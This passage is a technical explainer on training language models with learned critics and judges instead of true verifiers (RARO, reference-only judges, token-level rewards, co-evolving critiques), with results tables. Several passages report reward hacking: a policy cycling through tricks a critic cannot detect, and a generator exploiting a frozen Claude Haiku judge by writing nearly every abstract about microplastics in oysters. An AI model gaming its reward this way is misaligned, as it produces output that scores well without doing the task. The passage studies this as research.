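(1 − ε)¹⁶ + ε¹⁶

This is about 85% at ε = 0.01 and 19% at ε = 0.1. The same formula gave the share of mathematics problems where a policy's attempts all succeed or all fail. Here, every answer loses in nearly all the equal groups.

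Groups with identical rewards provide no learning signal for GRPO, and *JURY-RL* (2026) notes that computation spent on them is wasted. Discarding and replacing them, as DAPO does, would keep the batch full, but at ε = 0.01 the policy would have to generate almost seven times as many answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) calls the share of such groups the "group-level reward uniformity rate" and uses it to compare language models as judges.

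The calculation is optimistic in two ways. First, fooling rates vary between questions, which makes groups with equal rewards more common. If the policy never fools the critic on half the questions and does so 20% of the time on the rest, the average is still 0.1, but 51% of groups have equal rewards instead of 19%. Second, groups with unequal rewards may not help either. If all 16 answers have the same 1% chance of winning, a single win is luck, so rewarding it teaches the policy nothing.

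### What a tie changes

A tie gives the policy a reward between those for a loss and a win. Suppose that 1% of its answers win, as before, but another 9% now tie. The chance that all 16 answers in a group lose is then 0.9¹⁶, so the share of groups with equal rewards falls from 85% to 19%.

Ties also remove a source of noise from the reward. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct and match the expert's. A critic that must choose can only guess on those four, so each wins half the time. On average, two of the correct answers get the same 0 as the wrong ones, and all four do with probability 1/16. If the critic declares ties instead, every correct answer gets 0.6 and every wrong one gets 0.

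If the critic receives a reward of 0.55 for declaring a tie, it does better to declare one whenever its best guess has less than a 55% chance of being right. With the reward of 0.5 used for poetry, declaring a tie never gives the critic a higher average reward than making its best guess.

A tie also gives the two roles a combined reward of 1.15 on Countdown and DeepMath, compared with 1 for any other verdict, so the game is not purely competitive. A critic that always declares a tie gives the policy no training signal, just like one that always picks the expert. Ties settled at about 70% of verdicts after 150 steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved only 41% of its test problems, so the critic probably declared many ties on wrong answers that it could not refute.

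Cai and colleagues found that the exact tie rewards mattered little on mathematics. With policy tie rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, validation accuracy was 40.8%, 40.2% and 42.0%.

### Guessing near parity

A critic that reads one answer at a time has the opposite problem when the policy becomes good. If the policy's answers are indistinguishable from the expert's, every label has a 50% chance of being right. A critic that guesses then gives the policy random rewards of 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for such rewards. This variance is useless because it comes from the guessing, not from differences between answers.

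Cai and colleagues give this as a reason for comparing answers in pairs. But when the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, a critic that has to choose one of the pair must also guess, so the option to declare a tie, rather than the pairing, removes the noise. Pairing helps earlier in training, when the critic can check the policy's answer against the expert's.

Another way to avoid a saturated signal is to use the critic's probability instead of its verdict. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train a separate judge that reads a single answer and, without reasoning, outputs one token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The generator's reward is the probability of A. When they trained a generator to multiply four-digit numbers, the judge's accuracy approached 50%, but its scores were still higher for answers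 closer to the correct product.

Both findings can hold at once. Suppose 95% of the generator's answers are correct and therefore identical to the reference answers. Even a perfect judge can identify only the other 5% as generated, so its accuracy on an equal mixture is 52.5%. The best probability it can give that an answer is the reference is about 0.51 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is still enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. Sampling a verdict from these probabilities would reward a correct answer from the generator only about half the time.

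This probability is harder to obtain in RARO because the verdict depends on the reasoning the critic happens to write. Averaging several verdicts would approximate it, but the critic would have to generate more reasoning.

### Results on Countdown, DeepMath and poetry

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, which is hard to do but easy to check. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems, and checking an answer often requires solving the problem. For poetry, the expert answers are about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. The poetry score is how often GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than the published one. The models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and all the figures are percentages.

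| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry win rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning with the model's own explanations added | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Iterative DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward based on the probability of the expert answer | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
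| Reinforcement learning with a true verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO came close to the true verifier on Countdown. On DeepMath, it achieved 60% of the verifier's improvement over the untrained model at 7B and 55% at 1.5B. This fits with DeepMath answers being harder to check than Countdown answers.

Iterative DPO works much like SPIN, with one new answer per question in each round. More rounds usually did not help. Countdown accuracy fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.5% after the second and 32.2% after the third. The 1.5B model's poetry score, out of 100, went from 53.7 after fine-tuning to 48.6, 10.3 and 29.3 over the three rounds. Cai and colleagues did not measure the probabilities of the expert answers, so it isn't clear whether they fell, as the probabilities of preferred answers often do under DPO.

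Part of RARO's advantage over fine-tuning comes from reasoning before answering. On Countdown, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 40.7% at every reasoning budget from 256 to 4,096 tokens. RARO's rose from 33.1% to 61.3% over the same range because it had learned to try combinations and reject those that failed. The fairest baseline for the critic is therefore one that also trains the policy to reason, by rewarding reasoning that makes the expert answer more probable. RARO beat this baseline on DeepMath by 3.6 points with the 1.5B model and 8.2 points with the 7B model.

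The critic is also useful after training. It compares the policy's answers two at a time in a knockout tournament, with four verdicts per pair. Choosing from 16 answers this way raised the 7B model's DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. Every pair in training had included an expert answer, but the tournament pairs included none, so the critic had evidently learned more than how to recognise an expert's style.

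### Removing one part at a time

The ablations use the 1.5B model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% | Reward rose steadily |
| No critic reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declared a tie |
| No pairing | 36.9% | The policy's reward varied widely |
| No tie option | 38.6% | No separate failure reported |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | Rewards oscillated, then the critic always declared a tie |
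| Separate policy and critic | 39.4% | No separate failure reported |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of test problems, and training runs can also differ by chance. The 2.7-point difference is therefore weak evidence that the tie option helps. Removing either the critic's reasoning or the replay buffer lowers the score by about twice as much, and the training curves show a clear failure in each case.

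The critic had to judge hard mathematics without reasoning. If its best guess was right less than 55% of the time, declaring a tie had the highest expected reward. Once it always declared a tie, every policy answer earned 0.6 and the policy stopped learning. The best checkpoint still scored above the untrained model's 29.6%, so the policy had presumably learned something before the collapse.

The replay buffer stores all the policy's past answers and supplies half of the critic's comparisons. GAD's pool of persistent negatives serves the same purpose but keeps only recent answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps. They think the policy was cycling through tricks the critic could no longer detect. Eventually the critic declared a tie every time, and the policy stopped learning.

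Because the policy and critic share one network, the policy may learn directly from the critic's task. On mathematics, the critic often solves the problem and earns a reward for picking the expert's answer, which resembles training with an answer key. On DeepMath, the critic's loss had eight times the weight of the policy's. But training separate networks lowered the score by only 1.9 points, so most of RARO's gain does not depend on this effect.

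Bou and colleagues use a judge that produces no written reasoning, so a critic does not need it on every task. Their results depended heavily on the judge's size. The table gives scores out of 100 on three tasks whose true verifier they used only for testing. The last task is to work out a molecule's formula from a line of text describing its structure.

| Task and generator | True verifier | Judge of the generator's size | Larger judge |
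|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code, 1.7B | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) |
| Molecular formulas, 8B | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) |

The generators trained with the judge had more training steps than those trained with the verifier, and plain fine-tuning scored highest on the formulas, at 94.5. Even so, a large judge learned a useful reward from reference answers alone. Damani and colleagues had found that a discriminator alone did not make bug fixes more accurate, but their discriminator was the same size as the policy.

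On the molecular task, the judge gave unequal rewards in substantially more groups than the true verifier did, and Bou and colleagues suggest this made learning faster. The judge also scored formulas higher when they were closer to the correct one, which suggests the differences were not just noise. The researchers skipped updates to the judge when its recent accuracy was too high, as Damani and colleagues did.

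### Oscillation on poetry and slower learning

RARO was less stable on poetry than on mathematics. The 7B model's policy, critic and validation rewards oscillated during training, though the validation reward rose overall. Cai and colleagues compare this to the way image discriminators overfit to temporary flaws in a generator's output. They also suggest that the task may be ambiguous, since a critic can reasonably prefer different styles at different times.

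Bou and colleagues saw similar cycles when they trained a 32B model to write abstracts for medical research grants. Their judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on old ones stayed high. The judge was therefore learning to recognise new tricks, whereas a replay buffer addresses the problem of forgetting old ones. People with biomedical training mistook the real abstract for the generated one in 55% of pairs, up from 44% before the model was trained, but the model's success at fooling language-model judges still fluctuated.

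Freezing the critic would stop the cycles but risks reward hacking. In another experiment, Bou and colleagues used a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick the real abstract from each pair and told it that the real ones were biomedical. The generator's reward kept rising, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

RARO also learns more slowly than training with a true verifier. On Countdown, it needed more steps to reach a similar accuracy, because the critic must learn to tell answers apart before its verdicts are useful. Each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath.

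### Rewards for every token

A critic could provide more information by scoring the steps of an answer. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train such a critic on experts' written reasoning. At each token, the critic estimates the probability that the reasoning so far is good, and the raw score behind that probability is the reward.

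The critic's good examples are the expert solutions and any policy solutions that reach the same final answer. Its bad examples are policy solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with deliberate errors added, so it learns more than how to separate expert from policy text. Without the comparison of final answers, a 3B model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 56% to 31%. On such problems, though, agreeing with the expert is nearly the same as being correct, so the method comes close to using a verifier.

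Fanconi and colleagues compared rewards from the last token alone, from every 15th token and from every token. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert solutions | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| Last token | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| Every 15th token | 78.8% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Every token | 38.4% | 64.6% | 89.6% |
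| True verifier | 89.0% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

Across three datasets and three models, scoring only the last token was the best of the three settings in seven of nine cases. With denser rewards, the learned reward more often rose without a lasting gain in accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues explain that scoring every token gives the critic more chances to make mistakes, which add noise to the policy's reward. The labels may add to the problem, because they mark every token of a failed solution as bad, including the correct steps before the first error.

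The policy also never receives the extra detail, because the method averages the token rewards into one number per solution before each update and gives every token in that solution the same advantage. Dense scoring therefore adds the noise of many judgements without identifying which step to change.

To stabilise training in these runs, RARO gave the critic 250 warm-up steps, three updates per policy update and a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches. Clipping extreme rewards made little difference. In a test on a 3B model, accuracy was 58% without clipping and between 52% and 58% with it.

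Dense scores are more useful for finding errors. Fanconi and colleagues planted one arithmetic error in each correct solution in a set and looked for the largest drop in reward. With Llama3.1-8B, that drop came within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The planted errors resembled those in the critic's training data, so natural mistakes may be harder to find. The critic that had left Qwen2.5-7B at 38.4% accuracy also raised accuracy to 55.7% when it chose among 16 sampled answers. Choosing among fixed answers is easier for a critic than training a policy, because the policy can learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

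### Critiques that a particular model can use

A written critique can show the generator what to change. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) study a process in which a generator writes a draft, a critic comments on it and the generator revises it. They find that critiques rated higher by a language model do not necessarily lead to better revisions.

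Replacing an 8B critic with a 32B one raised the rating of its critiques by 0.13 points out of 10, but lowered the score for how closely an 8B generator followed them by 0.22 points. For a martial-arts story, the smaller critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the generator did so. The larger critic also gave a direction for improvement, but it asked for coordinated changes to the symbolism, motives, climax and ending, and the generator could carry out only fragments of them.

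Kim and colleagues therefore reward a critic for how much it helps one particular generator:

1. The critic writes four critiques of the same draft.
2. The generator revises the draft once for each critique.
3. A frozen 120B judge reads the draft, critique and revision together. It gives a score from 1 to 10 for whether the critique found a real weakness, the generator followed it and that weakness improved.
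4. GRPO trains the critic on these scores.
5. DPO trains the generator to prefer revisions that beat their drafts.

Repeating the process lets the critic adapt as the generator improves. To check that the content of the critiques mattered, Kim and colleagues measured how much one revision improved an 8B generator's drafts on WritingBench before any DPO training. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

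| Feedback | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| Critique from an untrained 120B model | 1.49 |
| Critique from the trained 8B critic | 2.78 |

After DPO training, the generator's first drafts scored 75.96 with the trained critic and 76.72 when the critic and generator took turns training. They scored 75.41 with the untrained 120B critic, so the trained critic's advantage was smaller here than in the revision test. With critics trained for a different generator, they scored 74.62 and 75.08, both lower than with the 120B critic.

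If all 16 answers to a question fail equally, a reward gives the policy nothing to reinforce, but a critique can lead the generator to a revision it would rarely have written unprompted. DPO can then train on that revision. This works only if the generator is capable of making the change.

Ties can also occur in the critic's own training, because the judge's scores are discrete and all four critiques can receive the same one. Kim and colleagues compared the judge with Claude Opus 4.8, and the two agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that neither scored as a tie.
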